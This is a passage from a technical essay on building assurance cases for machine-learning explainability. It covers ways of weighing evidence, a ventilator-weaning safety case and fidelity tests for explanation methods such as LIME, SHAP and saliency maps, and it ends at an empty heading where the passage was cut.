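An independent reviewer can still be misled if the developer withholds information. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left "Open" or "Unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Both QinetiQ's representatives and the customer were falsely reassured. A reviewer of the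 triage model would therefore need to see every explanation method the developer tried and every user study it ran, including those left out of the assurance case.

Developers can also record the defeaters, or challenges to the argument, that they considered. In Hawkins's method, they draft one level of the argument, then look for defeaters before drafting the next. For the triage model, they might find that a nurse could misread the display, or that a study recruited only senior nurses. They must address each defeater in the case, and independent reviewers examine the result.

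Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump and doesn't test whether the method reduces bias. A developer could still record only the defeaters that are easy to answer. Rushby recommends several reviewers with different points of view, but worries that a case written for a single system will get far fewer reviewers than a published guideline does.

Criteria agreed in advance deal with selection more directly. Before a study, the triage developer and the regulator could agree which nurses will take part, what they must be able to do and what result would count as failure. The developer could not then quietly replace a bad result with a better one. The regulator must have a say in the criteria, because a developer working alone could set them low enough to be sure of passing.

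### Fixing the questions and leaving the method open

Regulators have options between prescribing a list of artefacts and giving developers complete freedom. Wilkinson notes that Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, recommended both prescriptive and goal-setting rules, and that Britain adopted both. Some laws and regulators already name documents that AI developers must produce. A middle position would set the questions every developer must answer and the criteria for an acceptable answer, but let developers choose the technique. The table shows how this might work for the triage model, using illustrative criteria.

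| Question the regulator fixes | Criterion agreed before testing | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the explanation, and for what decision? | Hospital staff confirm the role and the decision | Content and format |
| Does the explanation match the model? | A maximum error rate on the hospital's recent patients | Explanation method |
| Can the audience use it? | A minimum share of nurses who notice deliberately wrong scores | Display and training |
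| When would the evidence stop applying? | A list of changes that require a new test | Monitoring tools |

*The Explainability Trilemma* recommends documenting similar things whatever the technique, including how much explanation error the developer accepted, which inputs the fidelity claim covers and what role the explanation plays in the decision. Rushby proposes that professional communities write and scrutinise templates for developers to adapt. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors guidance on what information a safety case should contain and how its authors may structure it, but leaves the verdict to the inspectors' judgement.

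The most detailed example is SW01, a draft British rule for air traffic software that Penny and colleagues helped develop. It let companies choose their own standards and methods but limited what counted as an acceptable argument. For instance, all the evidence had to come from a known version of the software.

SW01 also required companies to support direct evidence, such as test results, with "backing" evidence that the direct evidence was credible. For a study of nurses, the backing might be records of how the developer recruited them. The rule set the required rigour on a scale of one to five according to risk, and the higher levels called for a second, independent argument.

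The drafters thought that a complicated requirement, a novel design or an inexperienced contractor should raise the required level of rigour, but they couldn't find an acceptable way to write this into the rule. Instead, the company would propose a level and the regulator would decide whether to accept it. A regulator of triage software would have the same difficulty deciding how many nurses must notice a wrong score, because that depends on how much harm an unnoticed error could do and whether anyone else would catch it.

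## How context changes the weight of evidence

Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that the only way to judge whether evidence is sufficient is to ask how well it addresses specific, explicit claims. Claims about explainability have to name an audience and a setting, so the same test report can be strong evidence in one assurance case and weak evidence in another. For example, a report that nurses used a triage model's explanations successfully is weak evidence that patients could.

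A tool might predict whether an intensive-care patient still needs a ventilator and plot the inputs that mattered most. Its developer might claim that intensive-care clinicians can tell from the plot when a prediction is wrong. As evidence, the developer could offer the plots themselves, a test with clinicians or a test with engineers.

### Relevance, sufficiency and probative value

The Turing Institute's three questions about relevance, sufficiency and probative value closely resemble ones that Burr and Leslie had already proposed. The main difference is that Burr and Leslie ask how far each item of evidence helps to prove its claim (its probative value), whether the evidence is sufficient for that claim, and whether the whole case is sufficient for its goal.

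The plots are relevant to the developer's claim because clinicians need an explanation before they can learn from it. They are not sufficient, because clinicians might misread them. A good test with clinicians might be sufficient for this claim, but the assurance case as a whole could still fail if its goal also covers patients' families and the developer has no evidence about them.

Burr and Leslie borrow from the law, where a fact has to be relevant, material and admissible. A relevant fact is immaterial if nobody disputes it. If the hospital already accepts that the tool shows a plot with every prediction, screenshots of the plots add nothing. Courts also exclude some relevant evidence, such as hearsay, as inadmissible. Assurance cases have no standard rules of admissibility, but a regulator could write some. For example, it could refuse to consider a study if the developer chose the pass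 mark after seeing the results.

Some argue that whether something counts as evidence depends on who receives it. A reviewer who trusts the developer may accept a plain statement, while an external auditor would ask for documents. People do behave this way, but persuading the recipient can't be the whole test. A hospital manager might find a colourful plot very persuasive, even though developers can produce equally colourful plots for useless explanations.

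### From something measured to something useful

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a stricter way to build assurance cases, in which evidence supports a claim in two steps. The first step establishes "something measured" (what the evidence is), and the second uses it to support "something useful" (what the evidence means). In one of their examples, the measured claim is that software tests reached a certain level of coverage, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code.

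The second step needs a theory that explains why the measurement supports the useful claim. It also needs side-claims, which state the conditions that must hold for the theory to apply.

For the intensive-care tool, the measured claim might be that clinicians in a test caught most of the wrong predictions when they had the plots. The useful claim is that clinicians on the ward can tell from the explanation when a prediction is wrong. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the developer needs at least three side-claims: that the participants were like the ward's clinicians, that the errors in the test were like those the model makes in practice, and that the participants used the plots to find them. If they found the errors by reading the patients' notes instead, the useful claim could be false even though the measured claim was true.

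Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a story from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour to its planes, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in those that returned. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but the count left out the planes that didn't return. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures showed where a plane could be hit and survive, so the armour should go where the returning planes had fewer holes, such as the engines.

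A survey of the clinicians who still open the explanations six months after launch could mislead a developer. High ratings would show that the remaining users like the explanations, but clinicians who found them confusing might have stopped opening them in the first week.

The useful claim may also have several parts that need separate support. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of drawing a card from a pack. Learning that the card is an ace is some evidence that it is the ace of hearts, which is a red card, but no evidence that the card is red. Similarly, a test in a quiet room might support the claim that clinicians receive the plot in time and can use it to find errors, because it supports the part about finding errors, but it would provide no evidence that the plot arrives in time.

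### How defeaters reduce the weight

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as hospital records showing that clinicians followed wrong predictions while looking at the plot. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as participants having already seen the test cases. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as clinicians having used the patients' notes to spot the wrong predictions and ignored the plots.

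In a hypothetical safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks, a company has to show that it can take a dangerous model offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack. Part of its evidence is a successful test of its emergency protocol. The defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under time pressure. The test result is still accurate, but it no longer provides much reason to expect the same result in an emergency.

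Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, a claim generally becomes unsupported, rather than false, if a defeater against it turns out to be right. The developer then has to change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt and justify treating it as insignificant. If the developer refutes the defeater, the claim returns to its previous status.

Experts disagree about whether a developer deserves extra credit for finding and resolving defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that some think resolving a defeater only returns the argument to where it was, while others think that finding and resolving doubts should increase confidence. Extra credit seems reasonable if the defeater was serious. If refuting trivial objections also earns credit, however, the developer who lists the most defeaters will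 get the most credit.

### The mathematics of weight

A reviewer could simply ask how probable the claim C is, given the evidence E. This is written P(C|E). The trouble is that the reviewer may have been almost certain of the claim already, in which case P(C|E) would be high even if the evidence contributed nothing. Measures of weight therefore compare two probabilities. One, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to Keynes, compares belief before and after the evidence:

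Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

Another approach is to ask whether the evidence distinguishes a world in which the claim is true from one in which it is false. The likelihood ratio does this:

likelihood ratio = P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

The top number is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom number is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless for this claim. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

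The logarithm of the ratio is Good's measure, which comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking during the Second World War. It is positive for evidence that supports a claim, negative for evidence that opposes it and zero for evidence that does neither. Because the measure is a logarithm, the weights of independent items of evidence can be added.

The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, from 1952, uses the same two probabilities but always falls between −1 and 1:

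KO(C, E) = [P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

The measure equals (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the likelihood ratio, so it always ranks evidence in the same order as the ratio.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, define all of these measures and several others, but don't single out the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure. Their 2024 paper covers only Keynes's measure, a version of it based on likelihoods, and Good's measure, and refers readers to the earlier report for the rest. They recommend using several measures because an expert has to think about different probabilities for each one. To use Good's measure, for instance, the expert has to consider how the evidence could have come about if the claim were false.

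The reviewer uses the weight of the evidence to update their belief in the claim, multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

### A worked example

Let C be the claim that intensive-care clinicians can tell from the explanation when a prediction is wrong, and suppose a reviewer starts with no view on it, so P(C) = 0.5. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and the logarithms are base 10.

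| Evidence | Chance of getting it if the claim is true | Chance of getting it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure | Kemeny–Oppenheim | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plot for every prediction | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| A passed test with intensive-care clinicians | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The same test, passed by engineers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

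For the clinicians' test, the starting odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

The plots barely change the reviewer's belief, although they have the highest probability in the first column of numbers. Nearly every developer can supply plots, including developers whose explanations nobody can use. The engineers' test is only slightly stronger evidence that clinicians would succeed, because engineers who read such plots every week would often pass even if clinicians could not.

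Unfavourable results also change a reviewer's belief, sometimes more than favourable ones do. If the developer can't supply a plot for every prediction, belief falls from 0.5 to 0.33, because that failure has a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. Supplying every plot would change belief much less. If the clinicians fail their test, belief falls to 0.20.

A more sceptical reviewer might start at 0.1, perhaps because they assume a system is opaque until someone shows otherwise. The clinicians' test still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but this reviewer's belief rises only to 0.31. Two people can therefore agree about the weight of a test and still disagree about whether the developer has shown enough. Barrett and colleagues argue that the required confidence should increase with the harm a system could do.

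The choice of measure can affect how impressive a result looks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert whose belief in a claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, and they call this "rather lukewarm". But a claim that starts at 0.5 can't score more than 0.30 on that measure, because belief can't rise above 1. The same change scores 0.95 on Good's measure, which has no upper limit. A reviewer who sets a pass mark for weight needs to know which measure the developer used and the starting level of belief.

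### Why overlapping evidence cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the developer runs the clinicians' test twice and gets two passes. The reviewer can multiply 4 by 4 only if the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. The odds would then be 16 to 1, which is a belief of 0.94.

If the same clinicians look at the same cases a week later, the results are not independent. They may pass again because they remember the answers. The second likelihood ratio has to take account of the first result:

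P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|not C and E₁)

Suppose that after a first pass, the clinicians would pass again 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% if it were false. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which raises belief in the claim from 0.80 to 0.81.

Sometimes one piece of evidence implies another. The clinicians needed the tool's plots to take the test, so once the reviewer knows they passed, evidence that the plots exist adds almost nothing. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the plots and the test would count the plots twice.

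Bloomfield and Rushby show what makes a second item valuable:

P(C|E₂ and E₁) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

The left side is how much the second item increases belief in the claim. The increase is largest when the second item would be surprising given only the first, but not surprising if the claim were also true. This is a mathematical reason to look for diverse evidence. In software, for example, they recommend adding an analysis of the code to a set of successful tests, because more successful tests would not be surprising.

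For the intensive-care tool, the developer could run the second test at another hospital, with different clinicians and different errors. Suppose that, after a pass on the first test, clinicians there would pass 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A second pass would then raise belief in the claim to 0.91. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a developer with money for one more study should usually change something from the first study instead of repeating it exactly.

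### The ventilator-weaning case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety case for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Clinicians who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

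The goal here is safety, so the explanations are evidence about the model, and nobody tests whether clinicians can use them. The case still illustrates the two steps well, because each artefact supports a measured claim quite well and a useful claim less well.

| Artefact | Something measured | Something useful | What the link depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of models | One neural network separates the two groups of patients best | Choosing it over an interpretable model is justified | Better separation leads to better decisions on the ward |
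| Influence analysis | Some training patients pushed one prediction the wrong way | Leaving out similar patients makes the model safer | The pattern holds for other predictions |
| Feature ranking | The top inputs match clinical knowledge | The model relies on valid clinical signs | The ranking reflects how the model works |
| Counterfactuals | Five or more inputs changed in each example | The model is robust | Other patients and other searches give similar results |

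Jia and colleagues compared six models by AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A convolutional neural network, which combines inputs through layers of learned filters, scored 0.923. Logistic regression, which people can interpret by reading its weights, scored 0.827. A plain neural network scored 0.784, so a more opaque model did not always score higher.

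The researchers chose the convolutional network and used explanation methods to make up for its opacity, but they say logistic regression would be the right choice if interpretability mattered more. The gap in AUC is good evidence that the network separates these patients better. It is weaker evidence about safety, because AUC combines results across every decision threshold, whereas a hospital would use one threshold and need to know how many patients would come off the ventilator too soon.

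The team also had to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube put back within 48 hours. Clinicians might have removed it too early, so training on these patients could teach the model to repeat the mistake. The researchers trained one model with these patients and one without, then picked a patient on whom the two models disagreed and the model trained without them was right. Using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, they found three of the patients who had needed the tube put back among the 15 most harmful training examples. They then left the whole group out of the training data.

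That is useful evidence for debugging but only modest evidence of safety. Two models will usually disagree about some patient, and the detailed analysis covers one such patient. The ward will also still have patients who might need the tube put back, so a reviewer would want to know how well the chosen model does for them.

To check what the model had learned, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. They averaged the scores over the whole dataset. The patient's level of sedation and agitation ranked highest, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The researchers compared this ranking with the medical literature, including an existing weaning checklist, and consulted clinicians.

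The weight of this evidence depends on how often a flawed model would pass the same check. Clinicians already use many of the 25 inputs to manage ventilators, so even a poor model might rank sensible ones highest. The near-zero scores for ethnicity and gender seem more informative, since a model that had picked up a bias could have ranked them higher. The check would be stronger evidence if outside clinicians had written down the ranking they expected before seeing the model's. It also assumes that DeepLIFT describes the model correctly, an assumption that needs its own fidelity test on the inputs the model receives in operation.

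The last set of explanations concerned robustness, which the team defines partly as not relying too much on any single input. They took a 78-year-old patient for whom the model strongly predicted continued ventilation and used a method called DiCE to generate three counterfactuals in which the prediction changed to removing the tube. The counterfactual with the fewest changes altered five inputs.

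Jia and colleagues treat this as showing robustness for that patient, but three counterfactuals can't rule out a fourth with fewer changes. All three also include the same three changes: a successful breathing trial, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode. Counting changed inputs also doesn't account for how large the changes are. They suggest that a measure of overall distance might be more appropriate for a robustness score.

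The paper acknowledges most of the limits. It says that one patient is not enough to show that the model is robust, and it marks that part of the argument as unfinished. It also leaves the claims about data quality and correct software undeveloped. The model had not been used in operation, and the paper doesn't present its evidence as sufficient for deployment, which would often require clinical trials. It concludes that explanation methods are valuable for a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

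### Audience, time, purpose and interests

The rows below use the clinicians' test from the worked example to show how context changes the weight of evidence. In each row, the clinicians have passed the same test and the reviewer starts at 0.5, but the claim or the circumstances differ. The numbers are again invented.

| Context | Chance of a reported pass if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
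|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find errors in conditions like the test's | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Patients' families, not clinicians, must find the errors | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Clinicians have one minute on the ward but had ten in the test | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.62 |
| Clinicians use the explanation to decide what treatment to change | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| The developer ran three tests and reported only a pass | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.03 | 0.67 |

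Changing the audience or shortening the time limit weakens the evidence in a similar way. Clinicians could easily pass the test even if families could not understand the plots, or if the clinicians themselves could not use them within a minute. This raises the second number in the row and so lowers the ratio. The developer could restore the evidence's weight by repeating the test with families or with a one-minute limit.

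The same fact can support one claim and weaken another, depending on the explanation's purpose. Jia and colleagues expect regulators and hospital managers to be interested in counterfactuals when deciding whether to deploy the model, because a prediction that takes a large change to overturn is more robust. They also suggest that clinicians could use counterfactuals to plan how to get a patient off the ventilator, and note that an explanation is easier to understand and act on if it changes fewer inputs. A counterfactual that requires five changes is therefore reassuring to a regulator checking robustness, but harder for a doctor to use as a plan.

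A study showing that clinicians understood the counterfactuals would not show that they could safely act on them. One of the three counterfactuals includes a fall in the patient's arterial oxygen pressure from 124 to 108. That is good information about where the model's decision changes, but no doctor would lower a patient's oxygen to get a better prediction. Jia and colleagues accept that the model doesn't recommend treatment and expect clinicians to form their own plans.

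The interests of whoever provides the explanation affect which results the reviewer sees. In the last row of the table, the developer runs three independent tests and reports a pass if any of them passes. If the claim is false, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, compared with 0.20 for a single test. After seeing a reported pass, a reviewer who knew about this policy would give the claim a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.80. With ten tests, the probability would be 0.53.

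Seeing all the results could reverse the conclusion. If the developer had one pass and two failures, the three likelihood ratios would be 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Their product is 0.25, which lowers belief to 0.20.

Burr and Leslie's point about trust applies to developers' incentives. A hospital that builds a tool for its own staff has reasons to find out whether they can use it, so its reviewers might accept less documentation. A supplier that will be paid only if the hospital approves the tool has a reason to stop testing after a good result. Even an honest developer will miss things, and Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the argument.

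### The objection that the numbers are guesswork

Many assurance case practitioners distrust this kind of arithmetic. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who mostly relied on reviews, defeaters and checklists to gain confidence in a case. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 had negative views of numerical methods, one had a positive view and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that qualitative evidence could be reliably reduced to a single number. The interviewers recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

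Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. By altering the proposers' own examples, they showed that every method could give implausible results. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system.

The problems get worse when a calculation covers a whole case. Barrett and colleagues found that in a fragment with seven components, each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the overall claim to reach 95%. If an explainability case had six necessary claims, each independently believed at 0.80, their product would be only 0.26. Deleting one claim would raise the total to 0.33, even though the case would be weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity but reply that removing a necessary claim breaks the logic of the argument, which reviewers should check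 before calculating anything.

Their broader reply is that the absolute values "carry little significance". They want people to use the calculations to compare arguments and decide where more work is needed. To weigh a single piece of evidence, they let experts choose from words such as "neutral", "confident" and "surprised", each of which stands for a representative number, or think about the relationships informally. Calculating confidence across a whole case still requires numerical estimates.

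Bloomfield and Rushby also use the Linda problem from psychology to defend human judgement. People read a description of Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The suggested explanation is that people are judging how well the description supports each statement, which is close to what measures of weight are for.

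This defence is limited. If people asked for a probability tend to answer a question about support instead, the probabilities that experts provide for these formulas may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby include one check. Keynes's measure and its likelihood version should give the same answer, so an expert whose four estimates disagree has made a mistake. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. The same is true of a method that Barrett and colleagues propose, which uses several language models in place of the experts. It makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not more accurate.

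The reply about comparisons is more convincing. In the worked example, a reviewer only needs to accept that engineers are more likely than clinicians to pass when the claim is false, and about equally likely to pass when it is true. The reviewer can then conclude that the clinicians' test carries more weight without knowing exact figures, such as the engineers' 60% chance of passing when the claim is false. A decision with a fixed threshold is much more sensitive to those figures. If the clinicians' chance of passing when the claim is false were 0.4 instead of 0.2, their test would still carry more weight than the engineers', but belief would reach only 0.67, and the claim would no longer meet a threshold of 0.75.

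Developers could also measure, rather than guess, how often clinicians catch errors without a useful explanation, by giving a comparison group plots shuffled between patients. If that group caught nearly as many errors as the clinicians with the real plots, passing the original test would carry very little weight as evidence.

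## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

If clinicians catch no more errors with the real plots than with shuffled ones, the real plots may misrepresent the model. Fidelity tests check for this problem without involving clinicians.

Nobody knows the true explanation of a neural network's prediction, so a proposed explanation can't be compared with it directly. Each test therefore checks for something that should happen if the explanation is accurate. For example, deleting the input ranked highest should lower the model's score. An explanation can pass some of these tests despite being inaccurate, or fail some despite being accurate.

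### Fit near a single input

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, g, to the real model, f, around one input, x. To test the fit, a developer runs both models on altered copies of the input, x′, and compares the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the error as:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² πₓ(x′)

The sum covers all the altered copies, and πₓ(x′) gives more weight to copies closer to the original. For example, if the triage model scores one copy 0.6 and the simple model scores it 0.8, that copy adds 0.04 times its weight to the error. LIME looks for a simple model that keeps this error low while using few inputs.

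A low error shows that the simple model predicts the real one well on those copies, but the copies may miss something important. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an article in a newsletter on AI assurance, describes a clinical model in which the effect of two biomarkers depends on the patient's age. If few copies cover the ages where this interaction matters, the simple model will leave it out and still fit well. LIME's usual bar chart also doesn't show the error.

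LIME's altered copies of records can also be unrealistic. Slack and colleagues plotted such copies alongside real records from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and the two groups looked very different. A developer should therefore measure the error on fresh, realistic records, not on the copies LIME used for fitting.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

Removal tests take an explanation's top-ranked inputs and check how much the model's score, s, depends on them. Two common measures are:

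comprehensiveness = s(all inputs) − s(all inputs except the top-ranked ones)

sufficiency = s(all inputs) − s(only the top-ranked inputs)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the inputs it names lowers the model's score, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those inputs leaves the score nearly unchanged.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a triage model starts with a score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if the patient has low oxygen, low blood pressure or both, and adds 0.2 for a fever. A patient with all three signs scores 0.9. One explanation lists low oxygen as the main reason for the score, and another lists the fever.

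| Explanation | Score without that sign | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only that sign | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fever | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Low oxygen is the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness, because low blood pressure keeps the score up when the oxygen reading is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that an explanation predicts and the actual change.

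Shanklin and colleagues argue that developers have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. If a nurse wants to know whether the score would fall once the patient's oxygen recovered, comprehensiveness is the relevant measure. Sufficiency measures whether low oxygen alone was enough for a high score.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed inputs. For images, researchers often delete pixels in order of importance and track the model's score, or start from a blank image and add the pixels back. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that which explanation method performs best in these tests depends heavily on the replacement, which might be noise or a patch filled in to match its surroundings. An image with many deleted pixels may also get a low score only because it looks unlike anything in the training data.

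Recent benchmarks try to control for these problems. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour rather than black, because Integrated Gradients often uses a black image as its reference. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the reference input to the real one. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for how much information the test removes based on each method's scores, because the usual tests may penalise some methods unfairly.

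A developer can also design an explanation method to score well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the scores from adding and deleting pixels. A high score from such a method is weak evidence of fidelity in general, so a reviewer should also ask for a different kind of test. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods trivially pass a check on whether the contributions add up to the change in prediction. SHAP is one of them, because its contributions add up by construction.

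### Checking the direction of influence

An explanation can identify an important input but be wrong about whether it raised or lowered the score. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested for this error in models that use attention, a mechanism that gives each word or image region a weight when the model combines them. Liu, Li and colleagues removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the explanation implied. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets, and the table shows how often the direction was wrong, on average.

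| Explanation method | Non-transformer models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

*Every Explanation Is a Simplification* reports that the input with the highest raw attention weight counted against the model's answer in 28–48% of examples, depending on the model and dataset. These figures don't cover the other highlighted words. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supported the answer or counted against it. With transformers, the design behind most current language models, assuming that a highlighted word supported the answer would have been barely more accurate than making the same assumption with random weights.

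Removal tests can miss explanations that get the direction of an input's effect wrong. On some models that answer questions about images, raw attention got the direction wrong about 40% of the time but still did well on sufficiency, which is a removal test.

Newer work still has difficulty with direction, meaning whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features extracted from a language model's internal activity. The researchers altered each feature inside the model and compared the effect with SHAP's scores. For importance, the correlation between the two was 0.26 in one version of the experiment and 0.28 in another, but neither version found a significant match for direction. A developer who wants to tell patients that something "raised" their score therefore needs a separate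 test of direction.

### Small changes to the input

Stability tests change an input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. If φ(x) is the list of contributions for input x, and ε is a small random change, a simple measure is the average size of φ(x + ε) − φ(x).

A low value shows that two nearly identical patients would get similar explanations, but not that either explanation is right. For example, a plot that gave every patient the same ranking would be perfectly stable. An accurate explanation can also be unstable, for instance if the triage model treats a heart rate of 100 very differently from 99. The developer should therefore also report how much the model's score changed in the same test.

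Some methods can give different explanations even when the model's predictions stay the same. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues showing that image changes too small for people to see could alter a saliency map arbitrarily. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes a 2017 study by Kindermans and colleagues, who shifted all the inputs by a constant without affecting the predictions. The shift greatly changed the maps from several methods, including Integrated Gradients, although for Integrated Gradients the cause was the choice of reference input.

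### Randomising the model's weights

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of its predictions should change a lot if someone replaces those weights with random numbers.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the weights of the model they are meant to explain. They randomised the weights of several image models layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM did not change, no matter how many layers were randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps did change.

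After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the model's layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. However, the positive and negative signs of its values had become scrambled, and its correlation with the original map, taking signs into account, fell to zero almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could have missed this. The researchers also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

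In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained models until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Although these models did no better than chance on new images, Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

Failing such a test is strong evidence against an explanation, because an accurate map would almost always change when the model's weights are randomized. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

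The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed the test. A developer therefore has to run the test on the actual model rather than just cite Adebayo and colleagues' results for the method. Researchers still run it on new designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its model's maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised.

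### Agreement between methods

Another approach is to run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define several measures of agreement, including:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree. The study also compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. LIME and SHAP ranked large regions, while the other two ranked single pixels.

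High agreement can occur by chance when the lists being compared include most of the inputs. The COMPAS data had seven inputs, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two lists of five chosen at random from seven would share about 71% of their entries on average, so feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

Explanation methods can agree well above chance without being faithful to the model, because similar methods can make the same mistake. Developers can also train a model to increase agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. When two methods disagree, both can still be right, because they may measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes near an input, while SHAP divides up the difference from the average prediction.

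People seem to choose between conflicting explanations rather arbitrarily. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would resolve disagreements, in 86% of responses they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

### Known-answer tests

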